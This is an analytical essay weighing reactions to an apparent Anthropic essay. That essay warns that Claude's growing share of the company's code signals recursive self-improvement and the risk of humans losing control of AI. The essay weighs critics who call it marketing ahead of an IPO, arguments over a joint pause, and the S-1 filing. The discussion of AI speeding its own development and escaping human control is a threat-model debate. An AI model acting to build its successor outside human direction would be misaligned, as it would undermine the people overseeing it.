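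Anthropic had supported only the option of a joint, verifiable pause, not a pause itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* included this distinction in its headline, with the words "calls for option to halt".

ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026) corrected the misreading and blamed Anthropic for it. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accused the company of being deliberately vague so that people worried about AI and people investing in it would each hear what they wanted. It pointed out that when CNN asked Clark whether the industry should slow down, he began, "We’re going to keep building it."

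Readers of the post objected that Clark had gone on to talk about easing off the gas pedal. One argued that wanting the option to pause later is a clear position, because someone can think AI is safe enough to continue today and still want a way to stop. The essay is clear about whether Anthropic would stop alone but vague about when a joint pause should begin. Favaro and Clark write that a credible agreement must specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, but they don't propose answers.

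### An early warning

Goldstein is among those who most strongly see the essay as a warning the world should act on. He thinks Anthropic is "absolutely right" to issue it and has understated the danger. The case depends on timing, because AI companies can see changes in their own work long before outsiders can, and governments need years to agree on rules and ways to check them. Favaro and Clark note that the inspection systems for nuclear weapons took decades to build. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, concludes that "waiting for proof may be a terrible strategy" because the institutions would be obsolete by the time everybody agreed.

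This is a good argument for preparing early, but it depends little on the line counts. It depends on how bad the outcome could be and how long preparation takes, so it would be nearly as strong if Claude wrote 50% of the code. The line counts matter for the claim that time is short, but they don't support it strongly, because engineers can merge far more code without AI advancing much faster.

Anthropic's inside access also makes its claims hard for outsiders to check. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't see the cause for concern. He took the growing share of AI-written code as a sign that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". The magazine also quoted a post by the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who said the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Axios noted that OpenAI had published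 its own concerns about the subject in December 2025. The two companies may have seen the same thing in their own work, or they may both have found that the subject helps them sell their products.

Later evidence has supported part of the warning. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed. But humans still direct that work, and Claude is still some way from building its successor alone.

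### A sales message before the share offering

State of Brand makes the fullest case for treating the essay as marketing. It argues that a company hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion has to convince investors that its advantage grows by itself and is hard for competitors to copy, and that a product that builds its own next version is the ideal example. In its view, people with a great deal to gain chose, framed and timed the figures, and publishing them through an institute with a public mission made them sound like disclosure instead of boasting. It doesn't accuse Anthropic of making up the numbers.

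Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay "great marketing" that creates a fear of missing out before the share offering. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who called the essay a classic "scary-sounding report" in The New York Times. Self-improvement had become a selling point by then. Tom's Hardware notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax had marketed a model as "self-evolving" in March, based on internal tests that nobody had replicated.

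The pledge to pause also drew suspicion. State of Brand called it the "cheapest kind of safety pledge", because it depends on systems for checking rivals that don't yet exist. Leo Fan, the founder of a computing startup, told TheStreet that a pause only a few labs could carry out would start to look like a way to keep competitors out. Nolan recalled that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that month that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", and the essay makes the same argument against a pause by one lab.

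None of this settles whether the figures are right. Anthropic's motive is no reason to think that engineers merged fewer lines of code than reported, because a company with that motive would also publish accurate figures if they were favourable. The motive is still a good reason to ask why the essay has a chart of lines but none of incidents.

Tom's Hardware has a stronger objection, that nobody outside Anthropic had audited the internal figures, and it doesn't depend on motive. METR's later work at Anthropic only partly answers it, because METR assessed the pace of AI progress and did not recount the lines of code.

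It is also doubtful whether a warning that humans might lose control of AI would attract investors. State of Brand argued that it would, because a dangerous model must be a powerful one. Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) instead expected the concerns to make investors pay less for companies whose main appeal was racing ahead. In TheStreet's story, Jialiang Chang of the security firm CertiK advised investors to model what would happen if a company had to stop, and to assign lower valuations to companies with weak safety controls.

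Two of the June commentaries proposed using Anthropic's prospectus as a test. State of Brand suggested checking whether it treated self-improvement as a risk or an opportunity. TheStreet told readers that the warning was real if the language about slowing down carried over into the risk factors, the part of the prospectus that lists what could go wrong.

In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". The core of the business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claimed that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Any slowdown would still have to include the whole industry.

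The warning did badly by TheStreet's test, but that result also counts against the idea that Anthropic was using fear to sell shares, because the company toned down the danger in its S-1, the document it wrote for buyers. The S-1 kept the claims about speed and gave new figures for Claude's share of the code and for output per engineer, both higher than in June. If the essay was partly meant to attract investors, the line counts served that purpose more than the warning did.

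### Faster coding under human control

Marcus accepts that Claude has become much better at writing code, but he calls the essay "to some degree" a "bait and switch". He argues that it warns people could lose control of AI, but its evidence shows only faster coding "entirely under human control". Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* similarly treats the evidence as ordinary adoption of a new technology, and objects that the essay never explains how Claude would learn by itself. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport describes recursive self-improvement as an old Silicon Valley trope that lets people avoid the technical details while discussing science fiction.

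This reading fits the two headline figures better than the others do, since neither figure shows who chose the goals. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic didn't separate the progress due to Claude's help from that due to more computing power, more data and human research. Without that breakdown, a reader of the June essay couldn't tell whether the loop had sped up AI progress.

Part of the dispute is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Marcus uses the phrase for AI that is a useful coding tool and says the industry has achieved it, while Favaro and Clark use it in its narrow sense and say it hasn't happened. Both sides agree that people were still in charge in June 2026, but they disagree about whether the change so far is a step toward losing that control.

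Besides code, Favaro and Clark cite Claude's experiments and its suggestions to researchers as evidence. In its objection, Techzine overlooks how the loop would work. Claude doesn't have to learn from its own experience to help build a better model, because it can write the training code and run the experiments for its successor.

Tom's Hardware had evidence that AI was still weak at longer research tasks. In RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, the best agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead with eight hours and scored about twice as high with 32 hours. The TasteVal results suggest that newer models have narrowed the experts' advantage.

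Marcus is right that the June figures don't show Claude improving itself, but the weak point of his reading is the step from "under human control" to "no need to panic". People can direct every project and still advance AI twice as fast, which leaves governments half as long to respond. METR's finding suggests that something like this was already happening by the autumn.

### Investors and managers

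Investment sites treated the figures as evidence that Anthropic's product works. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Flags Recursive AI Risks Amid IPO Filing* reported the eightfold rise in code as an eightfold rise in engineers' "quarterly output" and described AI development as accelerating itself. After Anthropic amended its S-1, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reported the newer figures to Chinese investors. It concluded that AI had moved from completing single lines of code to taking part in a full research workflow. The article ends with a notice that AI generated it.

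The figures show that Anthropic's engineers find Claude useful enough to rely on, but they are weaker evidence that Claude is better than its competitors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. Google may count differently, but other tools can evidently produce a high share too. An investor would learn more from comparing how the same engineers did on similar work with several companies' models.

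Some commentators presented the 80% figure to managers as a standard to meet. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* said the figure "changes the benchmark for enterprise software teams". In the viral post, managers were asked whether their engineers were three months or three years behind Anthropic.

A team can hit a target of 80% AI-written code without getting more done. If it types 1,000 lines a month, it can reach the target by having an agent generate 4,000 lines of unnecessary tests. Anthropic's count has some protection against this because the company doesn't reward its staff for lines, but a company that rewards managers for reaching 80% loses that protection.

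WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) concludes that companies should find out whether their review, security testing and approval can keep up with AI-written changes. State of AI suggests that they also ask how much of their work they can specify clearly enough to hand over. It describes Anthropic as a poor comparison for other companies because Anthropic builds the model, employs the people who trained it and runs it on its own infrastructure.

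The last of these matters because Anthropic's staff don't pay for usage as customers do. Suppose a bug fix is worth $800, and an agent needs $1,000 of usage at list price to make it. A customer would leave the bug alone, but Anthropic would gain by fixing it if the computing cost the company only $600. Its engineers will therefore give Claude more jobs and merge more code.

Usage costs Anthropic money too. When chips are scarce, it could sell the computing used for the fix to a customer for $1,000, so it loses that much in sales by using the computing itself. But an engineer who never sees a bill may ask for the fix anyway. The objection therefore doesn't change how many lines Anthropic merged, but it makes it more likely that some of them were worth less than the computing they used, and less likely that a paying customer would get the same eightfold rise.

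Figures from the S-1 give only a rough idea of what customers pay. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. The first number leaves out programmers, and the second doesn't show how many people share each bill, so neither shows what it costs to run agents all day as Anthropic's engineers do. But Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, so companies that have to pay for Claude can afford to use it for more small jobs.
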